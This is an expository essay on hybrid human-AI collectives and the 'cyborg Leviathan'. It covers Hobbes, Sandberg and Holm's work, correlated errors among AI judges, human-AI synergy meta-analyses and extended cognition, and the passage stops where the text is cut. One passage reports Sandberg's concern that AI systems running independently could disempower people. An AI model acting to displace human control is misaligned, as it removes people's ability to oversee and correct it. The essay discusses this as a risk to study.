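# Hybrid human-AI collectives and the cyborg Leviathan: how they might form, act and fail

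## What a hybrid human-AI collective is, and where the cyborg Leviathan comes from

A hybrid human-AI collective is a group whose joint results depend on interaction between its human and AI members. It can be as small as a team or as large as a state. Examples include a hospital team that reaches its diagnoses together with an AI system, and a government agency where software approves the straightforward cases and officials decide the rest. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist turned philosopher, calls the largest case the "cyborg Leviathan", a society in which people and AI run the coordinating institutions together and the AI parts grow dominant. The name combines "cyborg", a body that is part organism and part machine, with "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.

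Groups of people have long worked with machines. More recently, machines have begun to read, draft and recommend inside the group, so that people and machines react to each other. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) starts from the observation that AI agents are no longer only tools that individuals use in isolation. It describes the understanding of such groups as still at an early stage, since most network research has studied groups of people or groups of AI systems, and seldom the two together.

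### Hobbes's artificial man

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after nearly a decade of civil war in England. He argued that without a common power to keep order, life would be a war of every man against every man. People escape it by making covenants with one another and authorising a sovereign to act for them all. The introduction (quoted here from the Standard Ebooks text) describes the state they create as a machine. Hobbes reasons that a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, can be said to have an artificial life, and that human art can go further and imitate man. The state is "an artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one and built to protect him. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, counsellors are its memory, and civil war is its death. Reward and punishment are the nerves that move each joint to its duty, and equity and laws are "an artificial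 reason and will".

So the state was an artificial agent, at least as a figure of speech, long before anybody built a computer. The political theorist David Runciman makes a modern version of this claim in his book *The Handover*. According to Air Mail's review, also titled *The Handover* (2023), he sees states and corporations as earlier artificial agents and AI as the latest form. Runciman grants that people handed over much of this power freely and often gained by it, but he thinks the machines take more than people give them, since a state can require its citizens to kill.

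In the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that man is both the "matter" of the artificial man, the state, and its "artificer". The state is made of people and built by them. A cyborg Leviathan is not made only of people, and it may not be built only by people either once software designs the procedures an office follows.

### From a question about markets to the cyborg Leviathan

The current idea of the cyborg Leviathan began in a law faculty with a question about economics. Cyril Holm, a legal philosopher, held a two-year research post at Stockholm University that ended in September 2023, according to his Karlstad University staff page. The project included Sandberg and was titled "Law, Singletons, and Leviathan". A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is a single decision-making order at the highest level that can settle coordination problems and enforce the result.

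In Stockholm University's project description, *Law, Singletons, and Leviathan*, a free market uses individual freedom as a kind of calculating device. Each person works out what is best for himself or herself, and the results add up to high output overall. Law keeps the device running through principles such as equality before the law, the keeping of promises and the bans on killing and theft, which rest on values such as human dignity and liberty. The description gives a "non-negligible" probability to a computing system that coordinates production better than markets do. With such a system, high output would no longer depend on individual freedom, which raises the question of whether the values that protected that freedom should be given up too.

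That conclusion, "seemingly unattractive" in the description's words, follows only for people who valued liberty solely as a means to output. Someone who thinks dignity matters in itself can accept every step of the argument and still value liberty. But they can no longer use the economic case for freedom to support the moral one, as people have long been able to do. I suspect many laws rest on nobody having had to choose between the two.

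By October 2023 the subject had widened from markets to coordination in general. In *Serf's up*, a seminar at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Sandberg (2023) began with the coordination failures that lead to war, famine and pandemics, and the old proposal to solve them with a unified power, from Hobbes's sovereign to Bostrom's singleton. He claimed that societies already have something similar in law, a "natural intelligence singleton", meaning a distributed system that makes behaviour regular enough for people to find cooperation worthwhile. He meant literally that institutions are part of how a society thinks. AI could then go wrong in two ways. Systems that run independently of people might come to disempower them without anyone intending it, which he counts as a failure of alignment. Or the systems might work so well that giving up one's autonomy becomes the rational choice,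 which he calls "the serfdom conclusion".

Sandberg goes a step further in *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. He argues that if institutions from queues to markets already extend human thinking, then software can too, and AI most of all. He calls this a continuity thesis. It implies that individual autonomy, so far essential to material welfare, may become optional. His Foresight Institute speaker page, *Anders Sandberg*, lists a 2025 talk on the same theme, "AI & Leviathan", and he returned to it for Future Day in 2026.

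The word "cyborg" does not appear in the project description or in either abstract. It appears in July 2025 in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, where Sandberg describes a "creeping cyborgization of our organizations". Officials write dull reports with a chatbot, and other officials use a chatbot to summarise them. Later, software approves whatever clearly deserves approval, at any hour, and sends contentious cases to a person. Sandberg also uses the word for something he wants, which is for humanity to become "a kind of cyborg civilization" in which superintelligent systems guide and coordinate while people help to set the goals and values. He therefore fears one version of the cyborg Leviathan and hopes for another. Much depends on whether AI fits society's institutions as well as its users' wishes, which he calls second-order alignment.

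Holm and Sandberg's book has changed title. Holm's staff page lists it as *Law, Artificial Intelligence, and Leviathan*, while in the interview Sandberg calls it *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, with a subtitle about human autonomy, AI and existential risk, and says it is 600 pages long. It does not seem to be out yet, so readers have to piece together its argument from talks, abstracts and interviews, which give the theses but omit many of the steps.

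### What counts as a hybrid collective

In the procurement office of a hypothetical mid-sized city, two officials and an AI assessor decide which firms win contracts for road repairs and school meals. The assessor reads every bid, scores it for price, quality and risk, and drafts a recommendation. The officials can question or change a score, and they sign the award. The suppliers use their own AI agents to write bids, track which ones win and adjust the next round of bids. The office and these agents interact only through the bids and the awards.

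*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing such groups, formally defines a human-agent collective as a finite set of people, a finite set of artificial agents, an environment they share, a graph of the channels between them, and a causal model of how each member's action depends on what reaches it. An arrow in the graph runs from one member to another if the first one's output can influence the second one's state or action. In the procurement office, arrows run from the assessor to both officials, from each official to the other, and back to the assessor whenever a correction changes what it does next. A function maps everyone's actions together, plus outside circumstances, to a probability for each possible result. It does not require the award to split neatly into a human share and a machine share.

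The graph also has no natural boundary, because the suppliers' agents influence the assessor through their bids and the awards influence those agents in turn. An analyst can draw the boundary around the three members of the office or around the whole local market, and what counts as the collective's action depends on that choice.

A hybrid collective need not perform well. A procurement office that buys worse than it did before the assessor came is still a hybrid collective. The established definition of hybrid *intelligence*, which Dellermann and colleagues gave in 2019 and Hemmatian and colleagues adopt, requires people and AI to achieve better results together than either could separately, and to keep learning from each other. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, instead treat success as something to establish by observation, since the same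 interdependence can also produce correlated errors or weaken cooperation.

Studying people and machines separately and adding up the findings can miss how they affect each other. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that shows this. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Some played with a person and some with a bot, and the experimenters told them either the truth or a falsehood about which it was. Bots were better than people at drawing out cooperation, but this advantage disappeared once participants learned that their partner was a bot. Because the difference came from what people believed and not from the bot's skill, a test of the bot alone would have given the wrong forecast. The evidence for larger groups is newer, but *An Experimental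 Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) cites recent experiments in which mixed groups behaved differently from purely human and purely AI ones.

A group of AI agents alone falls outside the definition. Hemmatian and colleagues treat all-human and all-AI networks as the two boundary cases of one framework, with hybrid networks in between. The suppliers' agents would be an all-AI network if they traded only with one another and no person's action affected the result. They are part of a hybrid collective because the officials' awards do affect it.

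The line between a small hybrid collective and an ordinary user with a tool is harder to draw. An official who adds up a column in a spreadsheet is using a tool, because the official has fixed the task and the program makes no choices that anyone must respond to. The relationship is different when an official works for months with an assistant that suggests which bids deserve a closer look, and comes to rely on some of its suggestions and distrust others. Yasseri and colleagues use a broad definition that counts even recommender systems as artificial agents, provided that their outputs elicit human responses. By that standard, nearly everyone with a phone belongs to a human-machine system. A more useful test for a collective is whether each side adjusts to the other and the result depends on that adjustment. Some cases remain borderline under this test, such as a single question to a chatbot.

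"Cyborgism" is a separate idea from the cyborg Leviathan. The writer janus and Nicholas Kees coined the term for a way of doing research, and participants in two training programmes for AI safety researchers worked on it in 2023. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction from that year, describes it as using language models in ways that exploit their general-purpose intelligence while people retain control. Typically, one researcher at a keyboard steers a model closely. A person can take up or drop this method, but a cyborg Leviathan is a condition of institutions, so a citizen may live under one without ever having used a language model.

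### From one assistant to a whole society

Hybrid collectives vary widely in size. One person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, or many of both may work together in shifting arrangements. People also belong to several collectives at once. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call these collectives "centaurs", composite actors that are neither purely human nor purely machine, and expect each of us to move in and out of many of them in a day.

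The smallest hybrid collective is one person with an AI assistant, but this pair usually becomes part of a larger group. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg imagines his calendar software communicating with his host's. The two programs agree that a podcast would be a good idea, and each then suggests it to its user, forming a group of two people and two programs.

The procurement office is a mixed team, the next size up from a pair. It has a few members, who know one another's work and can still argue about a particular decision. Teams have problems that pairs do not. For example, Hemmatian and colleagues mention clinical teams that develop diagnostic blind spots because members misjudge which human or machine is responsible for which judgment.

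A firm contains many such teams and adds ownership, rank and a legal identity. Evans and colleagues point out that even without AI, a corporation acts in ways that no individual member can fully control. The ratio of humans to AIs in a firm can vary widely. Sandberg gives the example of a dismissed engineer who starts a rival company with himself as chief executive and a thousand, or a million, virtual employees.

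Unlike firms, governments make rules for everyone else, and they may soon use AI to enforce those rules on organisations that use AI themselves. Evans and colleagues propose that a labour department's AI should audit companies' hiring algorithms for unequal effects on different groups, which would mean one hybrid collective inspecting another.

A whole society includes all of these and has no membership list, no single task and no designer. The cyborg Leviathan concerns collectives of this size, for which the evidence is thinnest. Yasseri and colleagues note that much of the existing research concerns one person interacting with one machine. Experiments can also study teams and small networks, but claims about a society rest mostly on argument, simulation and analogy with older institutions, and results about pairs may not hold at that scale.

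There is also the matter of what it means for the AI parts to be "dominant". *The Accountability Horizon* offers one possible measure, the Collective Autonomy Index. For a collective with *k* artificial agents it is

Λ = (1/*k*) × Σ *A*(*mᵢ*) × *η*(*mᵢ*),

where *A*(*mᵢ*) is the autonomy of agent *mᵢ* and *η*(*mᵢ*) is its reach: the number of members its output can influence, divided by the largest such number for any artificial agent in the collective. In the procurement office the assessor is the only artificial agent, so its *η* is 1 and the index equals the assessor's own autonomy. Hire twenty more officials who all read the scores, and the index stays where it was. A society could therefore score high while people remained the great majority of its members, which agrees with Sandberg's picture. The index is blind to something else, though. With the same autonomy and the same channels,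 an assessor whose recommendations the officials sign unread gets the same figure as one whose recommendations they fight over every week.

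## Collective intelligence, and whether AI members raise it

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, measured against what its members could do alone. The result depends on which members serve as the comparison. A procurement office with two officials might make better purchases after adding an AI assessor, but still make worse ones than the assessor would alone. Researchers call it augmentation when people do better with AI than without it, and synergy when the combination beats both the people alone and the AI alone. Experiments have often found augmentation, but they have found synergy much less often.

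Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish collective intelligence from the "wisdom of crowds", which comes from aggregating the judgments of many people who have little contact with one another. Collective intelligence in their narrower sense arises when members interact and adjust to one another to reach a common goal. A hybrid collective can use either approach. For example, its members might score a bid separately and average the scores, or argue about it until they agree.

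### Pooling, division of labour and discussion

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, explains that pooling forecasts works because forecasters' errors are partly independent, so averaging cancels the errors and keeps the signal that the forecasters share. Suppose four officials guess the cost of resurfacing a road at 80, 95, 110 and 125 thousand euros, and the true cost is 100 thousand. They are off by 15 thousand on average, but the average of their guesses is off by only 2.5 thousand.

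Members can divide labour by working on different questions instead of all giving opinions on the same one. If one member checks the engineering in a bid while another checks the bidder's accounts, together they learn more than either could alone in the same time. In a mixed group, the AI can hold and search the records while people judge what is relevant. Hemmatian and colleagues recommend this mainly for large or dispersed teams, because in small ones it can displace the members' own knowledge of who knows what. A drawback of dividing work is that each part may go unchecked by anyone else.

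Discussion can correct mistakes when a member with the right reason persuades the others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges recruited online first chose which of two opposing statements they believed, and the debaters were limited to 50 words per response. Debate led the human judges, but not the weaker models, to correct themselves.

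But discussion can also make pooled estimates worse. In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Hemmatian and colleagues review, seeing one another's estimates narrowed the range of opinion, increased the group's error and made its members overconfident. Hemmatian and colleagues also report a well-replicated finding that connected groups reliably reach consensus, but the consensus tracks the truth only if influence is well dispersed. An assistant that every member consults concentrates influence, even if the members never talk to each other.

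### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the case for pooling in 1785. Suppose *n* people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and *n* is odd so that no tie can occur. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and the votes are statistically independent. Then the probability that the majority is right,

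*P*ₙ = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

rises with *n* and approaches 1. Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right.

If five judges are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right in 30.9% of cases, exactly four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With three such judges the figure is 78%, and with twenty-one it is 97%. It approaches 100% as the group grows because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near each judge's chance of being right, which is more than half. When members are usually wrong, the majority is right less often than each member is. Five judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority in 32% of cases.

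Independence is the hard condition to meet. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can still be correlated through common causes, such as the same witness report, the same training or the same noisy room. One response is to treat each set of shared circumstances separately, since votes may be independent once those circumstances are fixed. But in some circumstances the shared evidence is misleading and most voters are more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

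An AI adviser that every juror consults is a common cause of this sort. Its correct answers raise everyone's chance of being right, but a persuasive wrong answer can push the whole group's chance below one half on that question.

### What correlated errors cost

A formula from survey statistics gives the size of the loss. If *n* judgments have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *m* independent judgments it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

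*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten judges with *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges never raises that number above 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

Majority votes lose accuracy in a similar way. Suppose five judges and an AI adviser are each right 70% of the time. In half of the cases all five judges repeat the adviser's answer, and in the rest they decide independently. The correlation between any two judges is then 0.5, and the majority is right about 77% of the time, compared with 84% if the judges always decided independently. Adding more judges could raise the 77% to no more than 85%.

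If everyone copies a better adviser, one that is right 90% of the time, the group is also right 90% of the time. That is more accurate than five independent judges, at 84%, but less accurate than twenty-one, at 97%. Small groups therefore gain the most from copying a good adviser. Large groups with independent members have the most to lose, though few large groups are that independent.

Consulting several AI systems helps less than one might hope because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was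 right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A simulated panel with the same error rates but independent votes was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Models from the same company were only slightly more alike in their errors than models from different companies, and asking models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Groups of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. The comparison favors people somewhat because the human majority defined what counted as correct. If all the models interpreted a sentence better than most annotators did, Kohli's method would count their answer as a shared error.

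Forecasts of real events avoid this problem, because the outcome shows who was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) forecast 568 questions from the prediction platform Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation would appear among any forecasters with roughly the same information, since everyone who gives an event a 20% chance is wrong in the same direction when it happens, so it does not necessarily mean that the models share a flaw in reasoning.

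| Correlation *r* | Example | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Condorcet's assumption | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | Middle of the human range given by Spiro | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.39 | Kohli's nine AI judges | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | Spiro's three AI forecasters | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Correlation also makes agreement among advisers weaker evidence that they are right, so an official who gets the same answer from three chatbots has less reason to trust it than if the chatbots erred independently. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is correct in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers stand on each side in about 61% of cases, so a good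 panel often looks divided. Correlated advisers, by contrast, can be unanimous because they share a mistake. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent voters would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

### Whether AI makes people's answers more alike

These correlations are between machines, but for a hybrid collective it matters more whether people who use AI begin to give the same answers as each other. Most measurements of this concern creative work. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that ideas produced with AI help were less diverse than those produced without it (Hedges' *g* = −0.86, 95% confidence interval −1.33 to −0.40). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. This effect is large but rests on only six observations.

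Separate studies have also found less variety in AI work than in human work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human-written essay added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as an essay by GPT-4 did. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets and found the machine ideas less diverse in every one, though the gap ranged from small to enormous. Both papers compare human work with machine work, so they show what happens if people hand over the writing to AI, but may not show what happens if people only take its advice.

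*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examined what happens as more of a population adopts the same AI agent. Individual works improved and took less effort, but the collection as a whole became less varied as adoption rose. No single user would have noticed this loss, because their own work had improved.

The loss of variety depends on how people use the system. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphor writing, found the loss mostly where AI supplied the ideas. Groups that included second-language writers produced more varied metaphors, and still did with AI assistance as long as people generated the ideas. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI help made student essays better but more alike in structure, and that a different prompt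 to the same model could make them more varied instead.

A hundred officials could write their reports in the same style and still disagree about which bid is best, however, so similar wording doesn't show that their errors are correlated. Spiro's study comes closer to testing for correlated errors in people. It followed 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and tested whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards what the models would later predict. They had, but after accounting for movement towards the true outcome, the remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

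That null result is weak evidence. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it used the first forecasts recorded after 1 February 2023, only two months after ChatGPT's release. Metaculus forecasters also had good reason to ignore the models, which were much less accurate than the crowd.

More direct evidence comes from a setting where people could read AI advice but not question it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with 1,621 people and 65,840 answers. On every item that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. If many people receive the same advice, they will tend to fail on the same items, so their errors become correlated. I expect the effect to be smaller among experts, but this experiment doesn't show whether it is.

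### The c factor

The comparisons so far each concern one kind of task. People who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element general intelligence, or *g*. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for something similar in groups. They gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five, and found that a single statistical factor, which they called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for more than 40% of the differences in the groups' scores.

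Surprisingly, as Cui and Yasseri summarise the study, *c* did not correlate strongly with the average intelligence of a group's members or with that of its most intelligent member. It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading other people's feelings, took more equal turns in conversation and included more women.

Other researchers dispute both the factor and its explanation. In 2017 Bates and Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the effects of turn-taking or of the number of women. The same year, Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data and argued that a general factor explained little of the performance on most of the tasks. Woolley's side replied in 2021, when Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor,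 and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did.

Researchers disagree about whether groups' scores on different tasks correlate strongly enough to indicate a single group ability, and whether that ability is anything more than the individual abilities of the members. The larger dataset supports Woolley on the first question. The second is less settled, because the results seem to depend on which tasks the groups do and how widely their members vary in ability.

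If *c* is real, adding a strong model to a group could raise the ability of one member without making the group better at working together. Riedl and Weidmann similarly found that, in pairs of one person and one AI, the person's skill at working with AI was distinct from their skill at working alone. At least 38% of the variation in skill at working with AI could not be predicted from solo skill. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew collaborated better, but were no better at solving problems alone.

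### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the best-known summary of experiments on pairs of people and AI. It covered 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes, mostly using older kinds of AI such as classifiers. Combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Yasseri and colleagues note that the results were better for creating content, while there were losses on decision tasks.

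The 2024 averages combine gains and losses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination gained 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. People were apparently better at using a weaker assistant than at deferring to a stronger one.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a new meta-analysis of 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes up to late October 2026, with almost no studies in common with the earlier one.

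| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. The combination did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks. This fits the idea that division of labour has benefits separate from those of pooling, though the studies where the work was divided may have differed in other ways too.

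The figure for synergy is the less reliable of the two, because only 54 experiments tested the AI alone and leaving out eight outliers reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The gain over people alone was larger in smaller experiments, which can be a sign that disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues also accepted only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the AI systems will have been out of date by the time the results appeared.

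*AutoAnalysis* is itself the product of a hybrid collective. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the figures, and a model from another company audited samples of 30 at each stage. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors, and Kohli's results lend some support to that concern.

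One recent experiment did find synergy. Riedl and Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people, who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. Accuracy improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

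Conversation may succeed where advice fails because a person who can reply might notice a slip, supply a missing step or rephrase the question to get a better answer. In the advice experiment, people could only accept or reject the AI's advice, and they gained almost entirely by deferring to it when it was right. However, both models in the conversation experiment were old by 2026, and a stronger model makes fewer errors for its partner to find. The least able people gained most, closing about 59% of the skill gap, and gains were largest on the hardest questions.

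### Teams with AI members

Most of these experiments paired one person with one AI, but teams can gain and fail in more ways. The largest test inside a company took place at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods firm. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, first released in 2025, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair combined a commercial specialist and a technical one.

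Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better and pairs with AI 0.39 better. So one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a second person when the first already had AI barely changed average quality, although pairs with AI were more likely to produce solutions in the top tenth. AI also partly substituted for a colleague from another department. Technical staff working without AI proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but both groups proposed a mixture when they had AI.

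All four arrangements included people, so the experiment measures augmentation but does not test for synergy. If a firm needs one excellent idea and can discard the rest, the top tenth matters more than the average. A second person may then still be worth paying for, even if the averages alone might lead the firm to replace pairs with individuals.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) compared teams of two people with teams of one person and one AI agent. The 2,310 participants made 11,138 advertisements for a think tank in a shared online workspace. The mixed teams had 60% higher output per person, though this measure favors them because they have half as many people to divide their output by. They also wrote better text, while the all-human teams made better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements, which received about five million views, those from the two kinds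 of team performed about equally well overall.

Unlike the two experiments above, *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) put several people and several agents in one group. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5, and the group did a guessing task that rewarded searching widely. The agents searched better and used more varied words when people were in the group. People performed slightly better and made significantly more unique guesses when agents were present. Groups that mixed Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 agents also gained from the mixture but performed worse than groups of people and AI. This suggests that people added a kind of diversity that a second model did not.

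Mixed groups also seem to keep their variety for longer. Hemmatian and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups created material over successive rounds. The all-AI groups began with more diversity but lost it, and the mixed groups overtook them because people kept introducing new material while the AI preserved continuity. This is compatible with the finding that AI makes people's work more alike, since a population can lose variety when everyone takes ideas from one model, even if adding people to a group of AI agents increases that group's variety.

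There is less evidence on larger groups making judgments with a right answer, but it is encouraging. Abels and Lenaerts, in a 2025 study of groups of 2 to 16, found that mixed crowds beat both all-human and all-AI ones. The models were individually more accurate than the people but less diverse, so each made up for what the other lacked. Hemmatian and colleagues report that a few well-placed AI agents can improve a group's search and coordination, but that performance falls when people become a minority and lose trust and shared understanding.

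### When the AI is much better

A person can still improve on a much better AI, but the room for doing so shrinks quickly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. Assume that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer becomes the final decision. The combination then beats the AI only if

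*P*(person right, AI wrong, final decision right) > *P*(person wrong, AI right, final decision wrong).

In other words, the person must rescue more of the AI's mistakes than he or she adds by overruling it when it was right.

Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time can override an AI that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, only the person is right in 70 and only the AI is right in 270. If the person correctly overrides the AI in half of the 70, they can wrongly override it in at most 34 of the 270, or about 13%, and still do better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the 70 and 270 become 7 and 297. Even someone who corrected all 7 of the AI's errors would then have to defer to it in at least 291 of the 297 cases where they wrongly disagreed, or about 98%, and few people can recognize their own mistakes that reliably.

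In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a further obstacle in practice, which they call a "dominance trap". When the AI has a strong advantage, people can become less willing to correct it, and so leave uncorrected the few errors they could still have fixed. They also found that synergy can survive some excessive trust in the AI, as long as the person and the AI make different mistakes. The person's overall accuracy matters less than their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong.

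This gives a reason to show people only some of the cases. If the AI hands over only the cases it is unsure about, people have fewer chances to spoil a good answer. But, as Hemmatian and colleagues point out, the AI selects those cases by its own confidence, so people never see its confident mistakes. Having people check a small random sample of the confident cases would at least show how common those mistakes are.

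A person is most likely to still add accuracy on tasks where they know something the AI has no access to. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases, after the example of a formula that predicts a man's trips to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken. An official who has heard that a bidder's depot burned down last night should overrule the assessor's high score, however good its record. An official who merely finds the score surprising probably should not, and such a hunch deserves less weight as the assessor improves. Creative work leaves more room for people to contribute, because the 2026 meta-analysis found that people and AI perform more alike there, and because a group can use several good answers at once.

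## Institutions as extended cognition

The experiments on mixed groups treat each member as a separate mind whose answers are combined. Sandberg and Holm go further and treat institutions as part of how a society thinks. They draw on extended cognition, the thesis that tools, records and other people can be parts of a thinking process, not just aids to it.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes a player about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to find the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to move it into place. The paper compares this with a hypothetical player whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's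 work is thinking, it is hard to see why the button's work is not, since the only difference is that the implant is inside the skull.

The parity principle in philosophy is the general rule that if a part of the world does something we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head, then that part belongs to the thinking process.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the rule from processes to beliefs, a step that a reader can reject while still accepting the Tetris case. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened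 the notebook. A twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards but with "51st Street" in his notebook, would walk to the wrong street, so the difference between their beliefs lies entirely in their notebooks.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear. An official in the procurement office might rely on both a register of how past suppliers performed and the AI assessor's scores.

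| Feature | Otto's notebook | Supplier register | AI assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The information is easy to get at | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person accepts the information automatically | Yes | Usually | Only if the official has stopped checking |
| The person consciously accepted the information earlier | Yes | Only for entries the official knows | No |

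Clark and Chalmers regard the last feature as debatable, because people may pick up beliefs without noticing. They see no reason in principle why another person, such as a spouse, a secretary or a waiter who knows one's favourite dishes, could not serve the same role as the notebook. They thought the Internet would probably not qualify, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them, a description that fits far more people now than it did in 1998.

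The criterion of automatic acceptance is awkward for anyone who wants officials to supervise AI. An official who signs the assessor's scores without reading them comes closer to making the assessor part of his or her mind, whereas questioning the scores keeps it outside. The thesis only describes how people and tools combine, so a close combination can still be a bad one.

### The ship's navigation team

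Otto is one person with one tool. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) studies a case closer to an institution, the navigation team on the bridge of a US Navy ship. He treats the whole team as a single cognitive and computational system.

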